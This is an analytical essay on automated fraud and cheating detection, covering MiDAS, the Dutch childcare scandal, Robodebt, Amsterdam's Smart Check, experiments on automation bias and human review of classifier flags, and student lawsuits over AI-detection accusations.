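The District Court's account of Patti Jo Cahoo's case shows how little evidence the agency needed to find fraud. She collected benefits in the first half of 2013, and a former employer then said she had quit. An examiner opened a fraud case in May 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She didn't answer. A year later the agency found she had committed fraud and billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and ignored letters in her account because she was no longer claiming benefits. That was careless, but failing to open a message in 2014 is almost no evidence that she lied in 2013.

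Another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, had moved before the agency sent its notices to her old address. An agency witness said a human examiner had made the findings against her, but the log showed automatic changes a few seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The state collected $5,983.71 from her. Mendyk had reported the wrong wages, though she said it was a mistake.

CSG, a consulting firm, had advised Michigan's agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, but it also recommended that an examiner review each decision the computer proposed. The agency built a system that could decide cases without that review. The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015.

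### What the reviews reversed

The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from a partial review, which covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). But Carr gives it as the error rate for the whole period, and Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, applies it to all of the more than 60,000 fraud findings.

The agency's final review produced lower figures, which the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) sets out:

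| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the review reversed the findings in about 44,100 of 62,784 cases, or 70%. It excluded another 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. If the review was right, the PPV of findings the computer made alone was about 15%. The reversal rate isn't a false positive rate, because it leaves out all the honest claimants whom MiDAS checked and didn't accuse.

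According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most claimants whose cases were reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to commit fraud. If so, MiDAS often found real overpayments but misjudged the claimants' intent. The agency had an interest in this explanation, though, and its own figures cast some doubt on it.

A few months earlier, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases that had involved staff. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often difficult to get. Some of the claimants may have worked while collecting benefits,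 but the agency couldn't show it. In another 15%, staff reached the claimant and obtained new information. Reviewers found no overpayment in only 5% of the reversals.

The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A class action settlement, announced in the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022), provided a further $20 million. The settlement covered only people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, a group Carr puts at about 3,000. A separate federal case against the agency's supervisors failed because the plaintiffs hadn't shown a breach of clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

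Refunds couldn't undo all the harm. In 2017 a sheriff's office refused to hire Colvin, who had a degree in criminal justice, because of the fraud charge and the debt. A judge dismissed the charge in early 2020, nearly six years after the agency made it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch affair involved a learned classifier. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says an algorithm played a leading role in the scandal, in which tens of thousands of families were falsely accused of fraud and the government resigned. The model helped officials decide whom to examine, but much of the harm came from how the tax authority then treated people and from the law it applied.

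The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance. Parents declared their expected income, the hours of care and the price, and the authority settled the accounts later. From 2013 it used a risk-classification model to score each new application, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. Developers had trained the model on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, so it learned which characteristics tended to go with errors. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation found that the officials didn't learn why an application had scored highly.

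One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. People without Dutch nationality can be entitled to the benefit, and nationality is not evidence of whether a child spent 30 hours a week at a nursery. If officials examine foreign parents more often, they will find more of those parents' mistakes, and a model trained on the results will rate foreign parents as riskier still, even if they make no more mistakes than other parents.

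An official who took up a case could stop the payments and ask for contracts, invoices and proof that the parents had paid their own share of the cost. A family could lose the benefit for the entire year over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of childcare costs €12,000. The state pays €10,000, and the mother has to pay €2,000 but has proof of paying only €1,900. Under a proportionate rule she would repay about €83, the state's share of the missing €100, but under the all-or-nothing rule she had to repay the full €10,000. If the authority decided she had acted with intent or gross negligence, she also lost the right to an ordinary repayment plan.

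The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld demands for full repayment until October 2019, when it ruled that the tax authority could ask for less. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The inquiry criticised parliament and the courts as well as ministers and the tax authority, and the government resigned the following month.

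Some families got into trouble without a high score. When the authority suspected a childminding agency of fraud, it investigated the agency and stopped the benefits of parents who used it. It did this before establishing what each parent had done. Even a perfectly accurate model would have made little difference to the mother in the example, because her form did contain an error, which the model would have detected more reliably.

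### Averages and missing return journeys

In Australia, people on income support declared their earnings every fortnight. Under the Robodebt scheme, the welfare agency took the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office, divided it by 26 and compared the result with these declarations. A student might earn A$26,000 in a full-time job from July to December, then lose the job and claim benefits until the end of June. Her average would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so her 13 truthful declarations of no income would appear false.

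Before Robodebt, officials often asked the employer for details when the figures didn't match. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to provide them, which might mean finding payslips from years earlier. If she couldn't, or didn't reply, the agency could use her average income to calculate a debt. Hundreds of thousands of people received such debts. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it started, that the law didn't support averaging income in this way.

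In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped child benefit for thousands of families after checking travel records. Parents generally lose the benefit if they are abroad for more than eight weeks, so HMRC looked for claimants with a departure on record and no return. But a family from Northern Ireland could fly out of Belfast, come home through Dublin and drive across an open border with no record of their return, and some parents had booked a flight but never boarded it.

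HMRC stopped the payments before asking the parents to show that they still lived in the UK. It had dropped a comparison with payroll records, which would have shown that many of them were still working there. After journalists reported the mistakes, HMRC apologised, restored the payroll check and began giving parents time to reply before stopping their payments. Officials had treated a missing database entry as a fact about where people lived, an error that did not require machine learning.

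### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam's Smart Check is the most instructive of the five because the city tried hard to avoid these problems. It wanted a model that would send fewer welfare applicants to investigators, increase the share of those investigated whose applications were faulty, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the code and results the city calculated on its own data.

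Smart Check used an "explainable boosting machine", a learned model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs so that staff can see what raised a score. It had 15 inputs, including housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, but not gender or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to further investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether the flag made sense, another investigated, and a third made the final decision. Nobody lost a benefit just because the model had flagged them, but an investigator could ask for bank statements or visit an applicant's home.

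The training data came from past investigations, so the model learned what earlier staff had found suspicious. The city admitted that those labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but staff flagged only around 7% of people in ordinary work. A score that corresponds to a 56% chance that a case needs investigating, in a dataset where half the cases do, would correspond to about a 9% chance in a population where 7% do.

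The city also had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

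The model is harsher on Dutch applicants by the measure in the second row, and harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the others. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data were labelled as needing investigation, compared with about 47% of the Dutch ones. When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't equalise all these measures across both groups at once. Amsterdam chose the measure in the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

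The city then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly select people without Dutch citizenship than citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly select people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The staff's own choices were also biased, but in different ways. Staff wrongly selected women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

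To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among the rest. This removed most of the gap between nationalities on the test data. But it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the developers hadn't tried to correct.

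In a live pilot in mid-2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but the likelihood of an investigation finding a problem barely changed. In November the city announced that it would shelve the project.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low, which would have been easy to fix, but it found the reversed bias harder to explain. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry, last edited in September 2025, still lists as one of the model's advantages that it judges applications better than a staff member does.

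### Bad administration or bad prediction?

Defenders of automated checks can reply that the scandals were failures of administration, and that a good model in a well-run office would have been fine. This is largely true of Michigan, where any version of the software would have needed a rule for people who didn't answer, and the agency chose to treat silence as proof of fraud. Robodebt and the British checks also made claimants disprove inferences that the agencies had never tested. A parent who didn't answer HMRC's letter might have moved to Spain, but she might also have been in hospital or not opened it.

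These agencies could also see the gains long before the errors. Kohl reports that Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS started. The agency didn't finish reviewing the findings until 2017. In the meantime, nobody could tell from the fund alone whether the programme was catching fraud or billing the wrong people.

But the reply doesn't explain why investigators in Michigan did so badly. The agency reversed 44% of the findings they had worked on, about half the rate for the computer alone, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. The District Court's opinion suggests one reason: staff could apply the same logic trees as the software. A person who has to treat silence as fraud will reach the same answer as the software. And even a careful official can't work out someone's weekly wage from a quarterly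 average alone.

Smart Check is a better test of whether poor administration explains these failures, since the city planned several rounds of human review and attached no automatic penalty to a flag. The administration was decent, but the model still didn't find faulty applications noticeably better than the existing process did, so the failure was one of prediction. Smart Check also did much less damage than MiDAS, because a wrongly flagged applicant could expect an unpleasant inquiry but not a bill for five times her benefits.

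Prediction and administration fail separately, so fixing one doesn't fix the other. Michigan's reforms mostly addressed administration. The state banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies, and according to Kohl it cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud, but she finds it hard to say whether they should stop using algorithms to detect it. For benefit claims, prevention could be as simple as asking for weekly wages instead of guessing them from a quarterly total.

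### How much money the checks recover

Too little checking also costs money. When the pandemic began, Michigan's unemployment agency chose to pay claims quickly and accept a higher risk of overpayment. The state auditor later estimated overpayments of $3.9 billion, according to WKAR's *Auditor General's report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021). A further audit, covered by Bridge Michigan, put payments to ineligible or potentially ineligible people at $10.2 billion. This isn't an estimate of fraud, because "potentially ineligible" includes people who may have been entitled to everything they received.

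Money is hard to recover once it has been paid out, which is a reasonable argument for checking claims before paying them, as Amsterdam tried to do. By the end of 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had recovered more than $90 million and prosecutors had won 90 convictions, according to the agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023). The amount recovered was less than 1% of the auditor's larger figure, and the agency didn't attribute it to automated checks.

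The better evidence that automated checks can save money comes from simple record matching. Britain's National Fraud Initiative compares records across public bodies, for example to find pensions still being paid to people who have died. It reports savings of hundreds of millions of pounds in each two-year round. Each total combines wrong payments that officials found had already been made with an estimate of those that would have followed. A council that stops a wrong payment of £500 a month can count £6,000 in savings if it assumes the payment would have continued for a year, but the match saved only £1,000 if the council would have noticed the mistake itself within two months.

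Totals based on bills are even less reliable. Cahoo's bill was five times the benefits that the agency said she had wrongly received. If an agency sent out 100 bills like hers, it would bill about $3.55 million. If it later reversed 85 of the fraud findings, the remaining 15 would account for $106,000 in overpaid benefits, plus any honest overpayments among the other 85. Even if all 100 people had been overpaid, the total would be only about $710,000, before subtracting the cost of staff, appeals and refunds.

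To find out what a classifier adds, an agency has to compare it with another way of choosing cases. It could investigate a random sample of claims alongside the flagged ones, much as the US Department of Labor samples unemployment payments to estimate how many are improper. If investigators find errors in 8% of random claims and 10% of flagged ones, most of what they recover comes from investigating claims at all, and the classifier adds only the difference. Amsterdam compared Smart Check with its existing process before rolling it out, and the results gave the city a reason to stop.

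## Experiments on deterrence and on how people treat a flag

Michigan's records show what officials did with a flag, but not whether the state's checks made claimants more honest or what an examiner would have decided without seeing the flag. To find that out, researchers randomly choose who gets a particular form, warning or classifier verdict, and compare how the groups behave.

### Where people sign

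Redesigning the form would be the cheapest way to get more honest declarations. In 2012 Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people lie less if they sign a promise of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In one experiment, 101 participants had five minutes to solve 20 puzzles for $1 each, then threw away their worksheets and reported their own scores. They didn't know that the researchers could match each worksheet to its owner. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, recounts that 79% of those who signed at the bottom supposedly exaggerated their scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. A field study of 13,488 car insurance customers seemed to confirm the effect, and governments around the world tried to use it.

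The finding that signing at the beginning reduces dishonesty did not replicate. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) ran six experiments with 5,794 people and found no effect in any of them. The team included all five of the original researchers. The sixth experiment repeated the original puzzle study with 1,235 participants.

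Kristal and colleagues also noticed that the two groups of customers in the insurance data had already differed by about 15,000 miles in their earlier odometer readings, which the company had collected long before anyone signed the new form. In 2021 Data Colada reported very strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the data. The distances driven were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles, with none above that, so about as many customers had driven 40,000 miles as 500. Round numbers were also no more common than others in the new readings, although people who write down a mileage by hand often round it. The journal retracted the paper. The 2023 post added evidence that someone had moved rows between groups by hand in the puzzle experiment.

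Those results concern where people sign, and there is less evidence on whether signing helps at all. In *Collective Honesty?*, two of 20 people who signed at the top over-reported their scores, compared with nine of 23 who signed nothing, but the conclusion would have changed if two or three people had behaved differently. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports seven much larger studies, concludes that written oaths might reduce dishonesty a little. A signature still establishes what a person is responsible for, but a university shouldn't count on it to make many more students honest. Most of these participants risked no penalty for lying, though, so the experiments provide little evidence about a signature that reminds a student she could be expelled.

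### The Danish tax experiment

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied the real tax returns of a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent randomly chosen people in both halves letters threatening an audit.

People who received a letter reported more of the income that only they could report, and Kleven and colleagues found a larger effect when the letter gave a higher probability of an audit. People audited in the first year also reported more the next year, presumably because they now thought they were more likely to be caught. This is what the theory of audits predicts.

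The audits revealed an even larger difference between kinds of income. Where a third party such as an employer had also reported the income to the tax authority, taxpayers evaded tax on only 0.3% of it, according to *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, an earlier version of the paper. Where the authority had only the taxpayer's word, they evaded tax on 37%. About 95% of all income was in the first category, so the overall rate was only about 2%, and nearly nine-tenths of the evasion was in the remaining 5% of income. (Auditors can miss cash that leaves no trace, so the true figure for self-reported income may be higher.)

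People weren't randomly assigned to earn wages or run a business, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the people who do each. But the gap is more than a hundredfold, which is hard to explain by character alone. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* is a summary from NBER, the American economics institute that published the earlier version. It reports the researchers' conclusion that evasion is low in rich countries more because third-party reports make cheating difficult than because taxpayers are reluctant to cheat.

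An institution that can check a declaration against a good record therefore has a much stronger deterrent than a warning. A text detector provides no such record, and students may doubt that it works or learn to evade it. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) tested the effect of warning writers about AI detection. Judges compared pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and picked the warned writer's text as the human one in 54% of 1,999 comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. This small difference is ambiguous, because the warned writers may have relied less on AI or may only have edited its output more carefully.

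### Accusing someone with a machine's help

Most people don't like calling someone a liar. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a classifier changes this reluctance. The researchers had people write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. It was right 67% of the time. It caught 81% of the lies but also flagged 47% of the true statements.

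Then 2,040 judges each read one statement and decided whether to accuse its author of lying. They knew half the statements were lies. A correct judgment earned them £0.50, and an accusation could cost the author a bonus. With no classifier, judges accused only 19% of authors and were no better than chance at telling who was lying.

In another group, judges could buy the classifier's verdict for £0.05, and about a third did. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of these buyers accused the person of lying. In a third group, every judge saw the verdict whether they wanted it or not, and only 40% made the accusation when the verdict was "lie".

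The buyers don't seem to have been unusually suspicious. In a fourth group, judges could ask for the verdict but never got it. Those who asked accused 28% of authors, compared with 21% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Buyers who did get a verdict accused 58%.

The percentages that von Schenk and colleagues report imply these counts, with 510 judges in each group:

| What judges had | Liars accused | Truthful authors accused |
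|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 40 of 255 | 58 of 255 |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 94 of 255 | 61 of 255 |
| Verdict for sale | 83 of 255 | 79 of 255 |

Showing every judge the verdict more than doubled the number of liars accused and hardly changed the number of false accusations. Both numbers rose when the verdict was sold to judges who wanted it. Von Schenk and colleagues think that judges who wouldn't have asked for a verdict ignored it when it was shown to them. If so, the last two rows should look alike, and the difference between 61 and 79 may be mostly luck rather than a sign that imposed verdicts are safer.

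The finding about the buyers is more robust, and it bears on how institutions use detectors. A lecturer who pastes one essay into a detector because something about it bothers her has asked for a result, unlike a lecturer whose university scores every essay automatically. If lecturers behave like the judges, one who asks for a result will nearly always go along with it, so her own decision will add very little. But the judges never met the people they accused, and spent about four minutes on a task worth pennies. A lecturer has to face the student afterwards, which may make her more careful.

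In a later experiment, reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people statements about matters such as car accidents and surgery, together with verdicts from a made-up classifier. Participants relied more on the classifier when they learned it was 89% accurate than when they learned it was 54% accurate. But they departed further from its verdicts when it was more confident, above all when the verdict was "lie". Their changes either made the results worse or didn't improve them.

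Participants in that experiment hadn't asked for the verdicts, so the result fits with the 40% in von Schenk's study. A reviewer who rejects flags because accusing people is unpleasant will let off liars as well as honest people, so the result is less reassuring about false accusations than it might seem. Her rejections are more like raising the classifier's threshold than correcting its errors.

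### Learning from a tool that flags too much

The judges knew that half the statements were lies, which is far more than most institutions should expect. If only 50 people in 1,000 lied, the same classifier would flag about 40 of them and 447 honest people, so 8% of its flags would be correct. A reviewer who accused 85% of the people flagged would accuse about 34 liars and 380 honest people.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people notice and adjust for a similar problem when diagnosing diseases. In the experiment, 46 members of the public decided from lists of symptoms whether patients in Europe had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions said that colds are very common there and dengue very rare. Participants gave an answer, saw a model's advice and could then change their answer. They judged 60 cases with a model trained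 on equal numbers of each disease, and 60 with a model that diagnosed dengue far too often because it was trained mostly on dengue cases.

Participants partly recognized that the unbalanced model was unreliable. When their own answer was wrong and the advice was right, they took the balanced model's advice 55% of the time and the unbalanced model's 12% of the time. But they still picked up the unbalanced model's bias. Its advice roughly doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, and as the trials went on they chose dengue more often even before seeing the advice.

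So a tool that over-flags may lead reviewers to dismiss its correct flags and also to start seeing the rare problem everywhere. The evidence that participants neglected base rates was mixed. Before any advice, they chose dengue less often than colds, but they chose influenza about as often as colds. The study had 46 participants and gave them nobody to accuse, so it is only weak evidence of how staff would behave after a year with a bad text detector. Still, the mismatch it studied does occur in practice. Amsterdam, for example, trained its welfare model on a lopsided set of past cases.

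### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

The most direct recent test of human review comes from face matching, where researchers know the right answer. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, then saw a simulated face matcher's answer and gave their final one. The matcher was right on 72 of the 78 pairs, and participants knew how accurate it was.

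The matcher's help raised people's accuracy from 65% to 79%. But the matcher alone would have scored 92%, so giving people the final decision raised the error rate from 8% to 21%.

On the six pairs that the matcher got wrong, its verdict reduced participants' accuracy by between 31% and 45% of its starting level, depending on the viewing time. In 138 of 774 judgments, participants switched from the right answer to the matcher's wrong one. They did so a third of the time when their first answer was a guess, but only 7% of the time when they were certain.

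Participants switched to a correct verdict 1,513 times, and following the matcher was right in about 11 switches out of 12. Deferring to a good classifier is sensible for being right on average, but it doesn't protect the people the classifier misjudges.

The experiment is limited because the participants were untrained, each saw only six machine errors, and they could no longer see the photographs when they gave a final answer, whereas a real reviewer can usually look again. But other experiments have had similar results. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), 160 people using a matcher that was 95% accurate did worse on average than the matcher alone. A few people scored 100%, so careful selection of reviewers might help.

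How software presents its result also affects people's judgments. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that people who saw only a yes-or-no verdict leaned towards "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs, compared with people who saw a similarity score. But scores can mislead too. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants thought faces with higher scores looked more like the criminal, even though the scores were random. Of the participants, 74% identified one of the candidates as the culprit, although all of them were innocent.

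Reviewers may not realise how much they defer to an algorithm. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found that people were less accurate and relied more on the algorithm when faces were masked, but were just as confident. Human review may therefore be weakest in hard cases, where an institution most needs it.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or discriminatory. The European Commission's own account of the experiment (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

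### What the reviewer knows

Reviewers do better when they have evidence besides the flag. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), 801 untrained people looked at pairs of faces that commercial face matchers had wrongly accepted as the same person. (When checking a declared identity, this error is a false negative, because an impostor passes.) The reviewers caught some of these mistakes without seeing the matcher's verdict.

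Reviewers caught fewer of the matcher's mistakes at stricter security settings. Raising the threshold removes the easy mistakes and leaves pairs of people who look alike, which also fool humans. A reviewer's success with one matcher may therefore not carry over to a better one. Results also differed between matchers of similar accuracy, so an institution that relies on human review should test its reviewers and matcher together.

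Having people judge before they see the classifier's result helps only if their first judgment is kept. Hua's participants also answered on their own first, but could then abandon their answers. Hua and colleagues cite research in which a statistical formula combining independent human and machine judgments did better than either alone. A university could do part of this by having a second marker record her view of an essay before she learns its classifier score. But this helps only if her view is accurate enough to be useful, and the admissions officers who tried to spot AI-written essays were not very good at it.

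Sometimes the evidence a reviewer sees doesn't contain the answer. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) gave lending staff financial documents that AI had altered. They raised a concern that an actual alteration supported in only 14 of 132 judgments, so staff like these could sign off every decision and still correct very few errors. Three times, they called a document suspicious because of something that was also in the genuine version.

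The best evidence that human judgment can add something comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which some social workers saw an algorithm's risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. When workers saw a high score but chose not to investigate, the children came to no more harm than the average child in the comparison group. When workers had no score, the highest-risk children they left uninvestigated fared much worse. The trial found no significant benefit from making workers defer more to the score.

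These workers were deciding real cases, and they could weigh details in a report that the score left out. A welfare officer who phones the employer or a tutor who asks a student to explain her argument also has information beyond the score, but an examiner working to a deadline with only the classifier's output does not.

The difference matters because institutions often assure people that a human makes the final decision. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains, the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to override them, and that they stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine. It also cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, who had the training and authority to disagree with the AI. Automation bias still accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. An institution that wants to show its review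 works could add some flags it knows to be false to the review queue and count how many its staff overturn.

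## Who pays for a false positive: appeals, courts and legal rights

When a reviewer doesn't overturn a false flag, the accused person is harmed immediately, and the institution may never learn of its mistake.

| Cost | What the flagged person bears | What others bear |
|---|---|---|
| Time | finding drafts, writing replies, attending a hearing | staff hours |
| Data | notes, search histories, selfies, ID documents | the institution's risk if the data leak |
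| Access or income | a withheld result, a lost job or a closed account | an employer who misses a good recruit |
| Reputation | a misconduct record | bad press, if the case becomes public |
| Stress | anxiety for as long as the case is open | family members who help |

A false positive has almost no consequences for the vendor. A university pays the same licence fee whether the flags are right or wrong, so the vendor mainly risks losing a customer.

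Students at Australian Catholic University (ACU) experienced most of these harms. Bergin reported that internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Accused students said they heard about the allegations at the end of the semester, had little time to respond and then waited months for a decision. Staff asked some of them for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. One paramedic student handed over dozens of pages to answer a report that marked 84% of his essay as AI-written.

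ACU called the figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. That would be about 1,500 cases if the total were right. Some students whose cases were dismissed may have cheated without leaving enough evidence, and some honest students may be among the confirmed breaches, so neither figure gives the number of false positives.

The best evidence on stress comes from a very small study. UTS's *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (2026) describes a survey in which 22 of 771 students said their university had investigated them for some kind of misconduct. More than half of those 22 had extremely severe anxiety during the investigation, a level typical of the most anxious 2% of the population, and distress was worse in longer cases. The students answered from memory. Some may have been guilty, so the study measures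 the harm of an investigation rather than of a false accusation, though honest students have to go through the same investigation.

### Why cheap accusations lead to too many

Under the cost rule, an institution should act on a flag when the probability that the declaration is false exceeds C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn), where C_fp is the loss from a false positive and C_fn is the loss from a false negative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a university loses 1 unit when it misses a cheat. When it wrongly fails a student, she loses 9 units and the university loses 0.5 in staff time. The university should fail a student only when it is at least 90% sure if it counts everyone's losses, but the threshold drops to 33% if it counts only its own. If it lost nothing from false accusations, it would act on any flag, however weak.

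Compensation narrows this gap only if wrongly accused people get it. If the university had to pay the full 9 units but only one in 20 wrongly accused students won a claim, its expected cost would rise by 0.45, and it would still fail students at 49%. To have the right incentive, it would have to pay each successful claimant 20 times her loss. Making deserved appeals easier to win would also help, without requiring such large awards.

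A university can also have an incentive to be too lenient. It loses a student's fees if it expels her, but if it graduates a nurse who cheated, the harm falls largely on her patients and employer.

### Newby v Adelphi

Orion Newby was a first-year student with autism at Adelphi, a private university in New York. In November 2024 he handed in a history essay he had written with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. His professor gave it a zero and reported him after Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated. According to the professor's report, Newby denied that AI had written the essay but said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant.

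Newby objected in writing, citing two other detectors his parents had run, both of which gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written. The academic integrity officer still notified him of a violation and told him to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or face a hold on his registration. The next day the professor wrote to Newby that he had expected the officer's team to study the file and decide for itself. Instead, he wrote, its system "defaults you as responsible" unless the student contests the claim again. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later, saying a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

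Marber annulled the finding in January 2026. She held that the professor's email had undermined the accusation, that Adelphi had failed to consider the contrary detector results, and that it had not given Newby the adviser he was entitled to under its code of conduct. She also objected that the officer who made the finding had decided the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless. She cancelled the sanction and ordered Adelphi to expunge the violation from Newby's record, but did not award him the tuition and costs he had asked for.

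The judgment in Orion Newby's lawsuit against Adelphi was based on the university's process and reasoning. It did not decide whether Turnitin's detector, or any other, is reliable. It also contains no finding that Newby did not use AI to cheat, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that it did. The detector results from his parents were not strong evidence, since a detector that clears an essay may have missed the AI text. Adelphi could reject them, but only after considering them. The court is a trial-level court, despite being called the Supreme Court, so its ruling doesn't bind judges elsewhere.

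Newby's parents hired a lawyer because a second alleged offence could have meant expulsion. Many families would have accepted the workshop, and the university would have recorded another uncontested violation. Records of light penalties may therefore include more undetected false positives than records of expulsions.

### Students who lost, and cases still open

Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, lost against the University of Minnesota after a much fuller hearing. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that four graders suspected he had used AI in a 2024 exam that banned it. He sent a 35-page denial and chose a formal hearing, where he had an advocate and both sides cross-examined witnesses. The panel unanimously found against him and expelled him, and he lost his student visa as a result, according to Gizmodo's *Minnesota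 Grad Student Expelled for Allegedly Using AI Is Suing School*.

The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026. The university had submitted an AI-probability score, but the panel said it did not rely on detector evidence. It relied on irrelevant sources and missing citations in the exam, inconsistent testimony, and the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. That last reason is weak, given how poorly the admissions officers did at the same task. The court reviewed only whether substantial evidence supported the finding, so it did not establish who wrote the exam, just as Marber did not establish who wrote Newby's essay.

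A federal judge had already dismissed Yang's separate lawsuit in October 2025. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* explains that notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and a review on appeal satisfied due process. The dismissal was without prejudice, partly because Yang hadn't yet used all his remedies in Minnesota.

Yale first punished Thierry Rignol, a student suspected of using AI in an exam, for how he responded to the inquiry. A teaching assistant thought his answers suspiciously long and well punctuated, and a professor then ran the class's answers through GPTZero, according to the lawsuit as summarised in Poets&Quants' *Denying Alleged AI Use, EMBA Student Sues Yale SOM Over Year-Long Suspension*. eDiscovery Today's *Yale AI-Cheating Dispute* (2026) reports that Rignol sent the honour committee his original file within an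 hour of its request. When the committee also wanted to examine his laptop, he asked whether that could wait until the following week. That evening it suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming", without deciding whether he had used AI. In late November 2024 it also found that he had broken the exam rules and gave him an F.

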